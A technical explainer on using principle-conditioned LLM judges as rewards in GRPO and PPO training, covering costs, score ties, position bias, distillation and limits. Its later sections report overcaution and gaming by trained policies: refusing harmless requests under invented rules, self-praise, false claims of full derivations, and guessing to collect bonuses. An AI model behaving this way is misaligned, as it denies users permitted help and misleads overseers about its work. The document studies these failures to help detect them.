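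The comparison with Skywork also leaves it unclear how much the principle contributed. The Skywork model was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the developers' goal. RewardAnything might have produced much the same policy from the instruction "good responses are preferred", and only a run with that instruction could rule this out.

Wang and colleagues trained a larger policy, Qwen3-32B, with the reasoning version of their judge. For each prompt, the judge scored four answers by a principle that was attached to the training example but not shown to the policy. The policy's score rose from 44.0% to 55.6% on Arena-Hard v2 and from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Its MT-Bench score rose only slightly, from 9.38 to 9.50 out of 10.

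These are solid gains in general quality, but they don't show whether the judge can follow new principles, because the principles used came from the same data it was trained on. Neither team trained two copies of a policy under opposite principles, one favouring brief answers and the other detailed ones, to see whether their behaviour would diverge.

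## How is a principle-conditioned judge connected to PPO or GRPO?

A principle-conditioned judge takes the reward model's place in the training loop. GRPO needs only one number for each answer in a group, so the rest of the update stays the same. With a judge that scores the whole group in one call, as RewardAnything does, a training step looks like this:

```
for each prompt in the batch:
    answers = sample 16 answers from the policy
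    listed  = shuffle(answers)
    text    = judge(instructions, principle, prompt, listed)
    scores  = parse(text)            # a mark from 1 to 5 per answer
    if any score is missing: ask again; drop the group if that fails
    if all scores are equal: skip the group
    advantages = (scores - mean(scores)) / std(scores)
update the policy on the groups that remain
```

Yu and colleagues shuffle the answers and give each a neutral label, such as "model-1". The code reads the scores from the judge's JSON output and matches the labels back to the answers. The policy's prompt normally doesn't include the principle, so the policy has to learn the behaviour instead of following an instruction.

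With an ordinary reward model, the only step between sampling the answers and computing the advantages is one call per answer. The call always returns a number that doesn't depend on the other answers. A judge returns text that the code may fail to parse, and its scores may differ if the call is repeated. A listwise judge, which scores the answers in a group together, also can't start until every answer in the group is finished.

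### Calls, tokens and money

Scoring a group of $n$ answers one at a time (pointwise) takes $n$ judge calls, comparing every pair (pairwise) takes $n(n-1)/2$, and judging them all in one list (listwise) takes one. *Rufus-Air* sampled 16 answers to each of 256 prompts per step in its instruction-following stage, where a language model judged the requirements that code couldn't check. At that size, each step needs 4,096 calls with pointwise scoring, 30,720 with pairwise and 256 with listwise.

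These counts exaggerate the advantage of listwise scoring, because each listwise call reads 16 answers and writes about all of them. The following rough estimate assumes an 8B judge on an H100 that rents for $3 an hour. With many calls running in parallel, the judge reads 25,000 tokens a second and writes 5,000. The instructions, principle and prompt total 500 tokens, including 100 for the prompt, and each answer has 400. The judge writes 100 tokens about each answer and 100 for the verdict, which is close to the length of a sample evaluation from RewardAnything.

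| Scoring method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPU time per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 4,096 | 2.0M | none | 1.4 min | $0.07 |
| Listwise | 256 | 1.8M | 0.4M | 2.6 min | $0.13 |
| Pointwise | 4,096 | 3.7M | 0.8M | 5.2 min | $0.26 |
| Each answer against a fixed one | 4,096 | 5.3M | 1.2M | 7.6 min | $0.38 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 30,720 | 39.9M | 9.2M | 57 min | $2.87 |

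Listwise scoring makes a sixteenth as many calls as pointwise scoring but still uses about half as many tokens. Its estimated time is probably somewhat low, since a few long calls keep GPUs less busy than many short ones. At the same speed, an 8B policy would need 5.5 minutes to write the answers. Pointwise judging therefore takes about as long as generation, and comparing all pairs takes ten times as long.

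The length of the judge's reasoning matters even more. If the judge writes 2,000 tokens per comparison, judging all pairs takes 3.9 GPU-hours and costs about $12 per step. To get a high-quality training signal, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) nevertheless has a 235B-parameter reasoning judge compare every pair of answers to each prompt.

### Why comparisons can be worth their price

Pointwise scoring takes few judge calls, but separate scores can be unreliable. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models assessed six answers in each of 300 situations. The judges' assessments had a correlation of 0.71 when they compared each answer directly with one written by a person, and 0.36 when they scored the answers separately. By a standard formula for averaging noisy ratings, reaching 0.8 would take about seven separate scores per answer or 1.6 comparisons. A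 group of 16 answers would need about 112 pointwise calls or 26 comparison calls (52 if each comparison runs in both orders).

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large GRPO run that used such comparisons. Each prompt came with an anchor, which was a fixed answer from another model. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with the anchor on nine written criteria, including correctness, focus and tone. It chose one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better, and the code mapped these onto a scale from 0 to 1. Pointwise scoring had worked less well because each group's scores covered only about a quarter of the available range.

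An anchor has to be good enough to compete with the policy's answers. If it is too weak, nearly all of those answers get the top level and tie. Anchors from mid-sized models were useful at first but too weak by the end of training. Anchors also have to be correct, so the team checked their facts and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate anchor passed.

In the first version of this run, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. Switching to stronger judges and anchors prevented the collapse, but progress soon levelled off. After the team also fixed several reward hacks, quality rose throughout training. The team introduced the stronger judges and the anchors together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

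A team can avoid preparing anchors by using one answer from the group as the reference for the others. But *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, points out that the rewards then depend on which answer is chosen. The paper instead trains its judge on pairs and uses it to score each image separately during reinforcement learning. *IRPM* (2026) takes a similar approach to avoid the extra computation of pairwise judging.

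### Tied scores and stray marks

Marks from 1 to 5 leave little room to separate 16 answers. At least four answers must share a mark, and if all 16 do, the policy learns nothing from the group, though the team has still paid to generate and judge it. Full ties become more common as the policy becomes more consistent. If each answer to a prompt has a 95% chance of getting a 4, all 16 will get a 4 in 44% of groups.

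Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one wrong score in an otherwise tied group can do more harm than a full tie. *Rufus-Air* shows that in a group of 16, one answer that beats 15 tied ones gets an advantage of 3.75, whether it leads by a full point or by 0.1. This mattered in the recipe's web-search stage, where a 32B judge compared final answers with known ones and gave partial credit. The judge sometimes scored the same answer differently on a second reading, and the division made that noise look like a real success.

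The team therefore ran GRPO with and without the division. The version without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched evaluation (55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7). This is only one pair of runs, and the judge had reference answers, so its marks were probably less noisy than marks for tone would be. *R3* (2025), which trains a judge to follow written rubrics, reports weaker and less stable results with GRPO than with DPO, and also attributes them to poorly calibrated scores.

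Ranking the answers removes ties. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) turns a ranking of $G$ answers into rewards from 1 to −1:

$$r_i = 1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{pos}_i}{G-1},$$

where the best answer has position 0. But every group then has the same spread. After GRPO's normalisation, the top answer of 16 always gets an advantage of 1.58, even if all 16 are equally good. It is safer to use the marks as the reward and let the ranking add only a small bonus that separates ties. This works only without the division by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the bonus to full size in a tied group.

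Another way to get finer scores is to use the judge's probabilities for its possible verdicts. Reflection AI tried this and found that the scores saturated during training, so answers barely better than the anchor got nearly the maximum reward.

Averaging repeated judgements gives finer scores and reduces noise. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports that, for judges that follow rubrics, taking a vote over five judgements instead of one raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 64.5% to 67.0% for a 4B judge and from 65.0% to 68.1% for an 8B judge. These gains are modest for five times as much generated text, so a team might repeat judgements only for groups in which the first scores are tied or nearly tied.

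### What a list does to the scores

In a listwise call, an answer's mark also depends on the other answers in the list. A decent answer may get a 4 among weak answers and a 3 among strong ones. This does little harm to GRPO as long as all the marks in a group shift together, because subtracting the group's average cancels the shift. But it can make the reward chart misleading, since if the judge grades on a curve, the average mark can stay at 3 while the policy improves a great deal. The team therefore needs a separate measure of progress, such as the win rate against fixed anchors.

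One terrible answer can also push the scores of all the others up to 4 or 5 and hide the differences between them. Still, judging several answers together can work well. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained policies with rewards based on a reasoning model's comparisons of several answers. These policies did better at maths, physics and following instructions than policies trained with ordinary reward models or rule-based checks.

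RewardAnything's choice between two answers depended on their order in about 17% of pairs. A policy samples its answers in arbitrary order, so a preference for the first position mostly adds noise. But if the code lists answers as they finish, short answers come first, and the policy would learn to write short answers regardless of the principle. Shuffling the answers prevents this bias but leaves the noise.

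To reduce the noise, the team can average each answer's marks over several orders of the list. Rotating the list puts each answer in each position once, but it doesn't balance which answers come before which. In the four rotations of ABCD, A comes before B three times. Adding the reverse of each rotation fixes this but doubles the number of orders to mark. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) compares rotation with several other sets of orders.

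With an anchor, a team can skip this averaging. Reflection AI kept the order the same for all answers to a prompt, either anchor first or anchor second. Position bias then shifts every score in the group by about the same amount, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group's mean score. Training can also reduce the judge's position bias. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) included each pair in both orders in its judge's training data.

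Sixteen answers of 400 tokens total 6,400 tokens, more than three times the longest input used in training RewardAnything. For some tasks, the answers don't fit in one call. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long research reports, found that most open models couldn't process more than two reports at once.

Even when everything fits, longer lists can be harder to judge. In the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time but the best of three only 60% of the time, and it put all three in the right order 47% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with three reports than with two, picking the best 91% of the time compared with 82% for pairs, so a team has to test its judge at the list length it plans to use.

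Showing the judge only the final answers, without the policy's reasoning, saves a lot of space. If the group is still too long, the team can split it into shorter lists and include the same one or two answers in each. Comparing the scores of these shared answers shows whether the judge marked one list more strictly than another.

### When the output can't be parsed

A judge may run out of tokens before giving its verdict, skip an answer or write invalid JSON. RewardAnything's training rewarded correct formatting partly to prevent this, but no judge that writes text is completely reliable.

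The code shouldn't replace a missing mark with zero. If 15 answers get a 4 and the code fills in a 0 for the last one, that answer's advantage is −3.75, and a group that should produce no update, because its actual marks are all equal, produces a full-sized one. *Rufus-Air* faces a similar problem in its coding-agent stage, where a sandbox may crash for reasons unrelated to the answer, and it removes those samples from the group before computing advantages.

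With a listwise judge, one broken output can leave the whole group without rewards, so a retry is usually worthwhile. The team should also log which answers cause failures. If very long answers often make the judge run out of tokens and the team drops those groups, the policy never gets penalised for length.

### Why PPO fits less easily

PPO usually samples one answer per prompt, so a listwise judge has nothing to compare it with. PPO's value model also has to predict the score from the prompt and the unfinished answer. If the score depends on 15 other answers that aren't in the value model's input, the value model can't predict part of it, and the error ends up in the advantages.

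A pointwise judge avoids this if a score of 4 means about the same on every prompt. Comparing against a fixed anchor also works with a single answer per prompt, but a stronger anchor lowers the score, so the value model has to learn how hard each prompt's anchor is to beat. The team could instead sample several answers per prompt, but it would then already have the group average that GRPO uses and would gain less from training a value model.

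SALMON shows that PPO can work with a principle-conditioned reward. Sun and colleagues used this combination to train Dromedary-2, a 70B model based on Llama 2. PPO raised the model's MT-Bench score from 6.91 to 7.37 out of 10, and its share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 89% to 98%. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* later used PPO with a 32B reward model that was given a principle about helpfulness.

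SALMON avoids most of the problems above because its judge is an ordinary reward model with principles added to the input. The judge produces a decimal score in a single forward pass, so there is no text to parse and ties almost never occur. The fast yes-or-no judge in RLBFF would suit PPO for the same reason.

SALMON chooses principles at random for each prompt, which creates a different problem for PPO. A value model that reads only the prompt and the answer can at best predict the average score across the principles that might have been chosen. Putting the chosen principles at the start of the value model's input would solve this. GRPO doesn't have this problem if the code uses the same principles for every answer in a group.

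### Making the judge cheaper

The judge can score finished answers while the policy is still writing others, which shortened each training step by a fifth in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Pointwise and anchor-based judging benefit most, because the judge can score each answer as soon as the policy finishes it.

A smaller judge also saves time. *Rufus-Air* used a 32B judge during its search stage because it had to score 512 attempts per step, and kept a stronger judge for evaluation. *Judging in Latent Space* compresses the judge's written reasoning into internal states. With five votes, its compressed judges scored 67.8% and 69.0%, slightly above the 67.0% and 68.1% for matching judges that wrote out their reasoning.

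The most drastic option is to distil the judge into an ordinary reward model. The team has the judge compare many of the policy's answers under the principle, turns its verdicts into preference pairs, and trains a Bradley-Terry model on them. *Constitutional AI* did essentially this in 2022, but it didn't compare the trained reward model with the judge used directly as the reward, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the distillation loses.

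The pairs should come from direct comparisons. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, a second judge agreed with 87% to 90% of the pairs built from comparisons, but only 47% to 53% of those built from separate scores, which is no better than chance.

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on the judge. Under the assumptions used for the table, replacing a listwise 8B judge saves about six cents per step. Replacing one that reasons for 2,000 tokens about every pair saves about $12 per step, or $1,200 over 100 steps, while labelling 10,000 pairs with the same judge costs about $4. After distillation, the team can no longer change the reward by editing a sentence. To add a principle, it must have the judge label new pairs and then train again. The distilled model can also become outdated, like any other reward model.

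## Which parts of the collect-and-retrain cycle does a written principle remove?

Yu and colleagues present principle-following judges as a way to avoid collecting new preference data and retraining a reward model for every new use. A principle works well when developers change what they want, but it is much less reliable when the policy has learned to get high scores from the judge for bad responses.

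### Switching from detailed to brief answers

Suppose a team has trained an assistant to give detailed answers and now wants brief ones for customer service. With an ordinary reward model, the team rewrites the labelling guide, samples answers from the current policy and has people compare perhaps 10,000 pairs. It then drops or relabels the old pairs in which people preferred the more detailed answer, and trains and tests a new reward model. At the prices given earlier, the labels cost between $13,000 (one crowdworker per pair) and $250,000 (three specialists per pair), and a typical vendor contract takes about six weeks.

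A team using a principle-conditioned judge writes a principle such as "Among answers that are correct and cover what the user asked, prefer the shortest," then checks the judge against a small set of human judgements. Two hundred pairs with three crowdworker labels each would cost $780. Some of the short answers in these pairs should omit something the user needs, to test whether the judge can distinguish brief answers from incomplete ones. If the judge agrees with the majority on 80% of the pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a badly worded principle but not to choose between two good ones.

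A written principle removes the need for the big dataset, the sorting of old labels and the new reward model, and the team can start training within days. But the policy will keep writing long answers until a reinforcement learning run changes its weights. That run costs as much as before, about $490 for a 7B policy and $9,400 for a 70B one by the earlier estimate for 80,000 prompts. For the 70B policy, the total for labels and training falls from $22,400 to about $10,200 with crowdworkers, and from $259,000 to about $14,400 with specialists. The new totals don't include the cost of running the judge.

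Principles therefore save the most money in subjects where labels are expensive, but these are often specialist subjects, where a general-purpose judge is more likely to miss a mistake.

The team also has to look for other parts of the reward that conflict with the new principle. A length bonus like the one in SALMON, for example, would counteract a principle that favors brevity. People still have to compare the new policy with the old one, because a judge that applies the wrong meaning of "brief" will also give high scores to a policy trained on that meaning.

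### SALMON's corrective principles

Sun and colleagues also used principles to correct a policy that was exploiting its reward model. In preliminary experiments, they noticed three behaviours that could earn high scores without improving answers. The policy gave general advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and added unrequested lessons, such as extra examples after solving a maths problem. They wrote a principle against each behaviour and kept the same reward model instead of collecting new comparisons.

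They tested the effect on self-praise with human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, adding a statement that the response was helpful, accurate and safe. The table shows how often each model still chose the better answer:

| Model choosing the answer | Original pairs | With self-praise added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before training on principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| SALMON, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
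| SALMON, harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON, corrective principles | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Language model of the kind that labelled SALMON's data | 68.4% | 20.0% |

An accuracy of 17% is far below chance, so the self-praise must have been added to the worse answer. This also explains why accuracy with the corrective principles was higher than on the original pairs. Once the reward model penalises self-praise, the added sentence identifies the worse answer. The result shows that the reward model followed the instruction, with a drop of about two points on ordinary pairs, but it doesn't show that the model became better at judging quality.

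The table also suggests that the weakness came from the language model that labelled the principle data, which was itself swayed by self-praise. The reward model was much less swayed by it before training on principles, when it had learned only from existing preference data. Three written sentences compensated for the weakness, but the researchers wrote them only after reading enough of the policy's answers to notice the problem.

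### When the criteria are wrong

A policy can also get high scores for bad answers when the written criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For some runs they used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria.

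After the medical run with this judge, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel picked the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but picked the original's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

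The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The policy learned to include more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

These verdicts come from AI judges, and each configuration ran only once. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in clinical consultations, at two model sizes and with every random seed. Training raised scores for coverage but lowered scores on criteria from physicians. The same judge scored the same answers against both sets of criteria, so the criteria must account for the difference.

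Better wording can fix this kind of problem. *Rufus-Air* originally gave a small bonus in its search stage for putting the final answer in a box. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed the bonus. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a complete list of faults is harder to write than a list of things to include. A general principle such as "rank any answer with a serious factual error below any answer without one" covers many faults at once, so it may be less vulnerable than a checklist of facts. The experiments used rubrics for individual prompts, so they didn't test this.

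### When the judge misses the fault

Good criteria don't help if the judge applies them badly. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their runs with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

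The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Their instructions already said that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, so repeating the rule would probably achieve little. Splitting a two-part criterion in two might help. A better judge would also help, since the strong one made about a seventh as many of these mistakes.

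Two other studies added instructions aimed at a particular trick, with opposite results.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One policy learned to claim that its answers contained a full derivation and met the rubric. Such an answer got full marks even though the derivation was missing. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for these claims. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second policy, trained with a different warm-up stage, rarely made such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

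So the judge could recognise the missing content once its instructions included checking for it. However, the researchers didn't train a new policy with the stricter instruction, and that policy might have learned a different trick. In a separate run, a policy earned credit by writing outlines of answers without the content.

Rewording failed in a study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained small judges to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used those judges to train policies. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring eventually got very high marks from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b. It did this by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that prohibited them, and adding text that praised the refusal.

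The judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers. The researchers added more rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it after several attempts. GPT-4.1 did no better. As the judge on Arena-Hard v2, it chose the 8B policy's creative writing over the baseline's about 90% of the time, which put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5.

Liu and colleagues also tested a 14B judge that doesn't reason before judging, giving it a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, agreement was 87.8 without rubrics and 89.7 with them. Policies trained with the fine-tuned judge and its rubrics still learned to exploit the judge.

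The two tricks probably had different results because a judge that checks can find what an empty claim leaves out, while invented rules confuse the judge about what the user asked for and what counts as a good answer. A longer principle doesn't clear up that confusion. To handle invented rules, a team needs a different judge, further training on such answers, or a separate check in code, such as an alarm when refusals of harmless requests rise.

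Before paying for another training run, a team can find out which problem it has by adding the corrective wording and regrading a few hundred saved answers, half with the trick and half without. If scores fall only for the answers with the trick, the new wording is worth using. If those answers still score high, retraining with that judge won't help.

### Why one successful check isn't enough

A principle that works early in training can stop working later. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy on questions from other benchmarks. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5%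 to about 46% by step 600. The same rise and fall occurs when a policy overoptimises an ordinary reward model.

Yang and colleagues blame criteria that stay the same throughout training. If a tidy summary at the top satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, the policy is rewarded for that shortcut thousands of times. They tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric at every step, with the same criteria ignored for every answer in a group. Late in training, this raised the average science score from the stronger judge by 6 to 7 points, but the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak. SALMON's random choice of three principles per prompt might help in the same way, although Sun and colleagues introduced it to make the rewards more varied.

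It is hard to predict when a policy will start exploiting a judge's bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each bias on two datasets, and the Qwen3-4B policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good answers.

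Exploiting a bias could make the policy much worse. With the self-praise bias, the policy's score on the medical benchmark HealthBench fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1. The same training without the bias raised it to 47.4. Yet some policies that exploited a bias did about as well as before on Arena-Hard, so a general benchmark with an AI judge may not reveal the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. A team can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but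 not to find faults in the rubric itself.

### What human comparisons still provide

People can often choose between two answers without being able to explain their choice. Meta's ad-writing model, for example, learned from clicks, so no one had to define what makes text appealing.

Even when people explain their choices, they notice different things. In the RLBFF data that Wang and colleagues built, most qualities that one annotator mentioned had no close match in the other annotators' feedback on the same answer. The matching was deliberately strict, so this exaggerates the differences, but one person drafting a principle will probably miss things that other readers care about.

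Comparisons can also reveal that groups of users want different things, if the team records who made each choice. A single principle written by the developers can hide that disagreement, and so can an ordinary reward model. With either one, someone has to decide whose preferences to follow or whether to train separate policies. Sun and colleagues recommend involving ethicists and other stakeholders in writing principles.

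Most importantly, human comparisons provide a check that doesn't depend on another language model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, three AI judges gave high marks to the invented refusals, but a person would have noticed the problem after reading a few answers. If a trick appears in 1% of answers, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including it. Collecting 200 comparisons a month, with three crowdworker labels each, would cost about $9,400 a year, compared with $156,000 for 10,000 new single-label pairs a month.

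Defenders of principles reply that comparisons also depend on a standard, which is hidden. Wang and colleagues note that the comment with the most votes is the funniest on some Reddit forums, while on a maths forum it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on those votes learns only which comment won. Yu and colleagues add that many public preference datasets don't document the criteria their annotators used. A model can therefore learn from a dataset to favour long answers without anyone having decided that it should. Users, lawyers and colleagues can read a principle and object to it before training begins.

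This is a good reason to write the standard down, even for a team that keeps using an ordinary reward model. But reading the principle doesn't reveal the habits a judge brings to it. SALMON's reward model favoured self-praise, although none of the written principles called for it.

### The new bill

A capable judge can cost a lot to run. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judge on four servers with eight A100 GPUs each, the same number they used to train the policy. A full run took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours, or about $7,700 at an assumed $2 an hour. Training the judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 more GPU-hours. A team can spread the training cost over many principles, but it pays for inference in every run.

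Renting a judge model avoids the cost of training one. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. With the token counts assumed earlier for scoring 4,096 answers one at a time, 600 steps would cost about $620 with the cheaper model and $13,900 with the stronger one. The stronger judge would cost slightly more than buying 10,000 crowdworker labels, and the team would have to pay for it again in the next run.

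| Cost | Effect of using a principle | What the team still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| A large dataset for each new standard | Removed | Nothing, if the judge can follow the principle |
| Sorting or relabelling old training pairs | Removed | New labels for old test pairs |
| Training a reward model for each new standard | Removed | Nothing, unless the team distils the judge |
| Human labels and managing annotators | Reduced | A few hundred comparisons per check |
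| Delay before training can start | Reduced | Days of testing instead of weeks of collection |
| Correcting a reward that the policy exploits | Sometimes reduced | New wording for a wrong criterion, a better judge for a missed fault |
| Deciding what counts as a good answer | Unchanged | Discussion among developers and users |
| Rerunning reinforcement learning | Unchanged | The full run |
| Comparing the new and old policies | Unchanged | Human raters, and tests of other skills |
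| Running the judge | New | GPU time or fees in every run |
| Obtaining the judge | New | Training one, or renting a general model |
| Writing and testing principles | New | Staff time, test pairs and regrading of saved answers |
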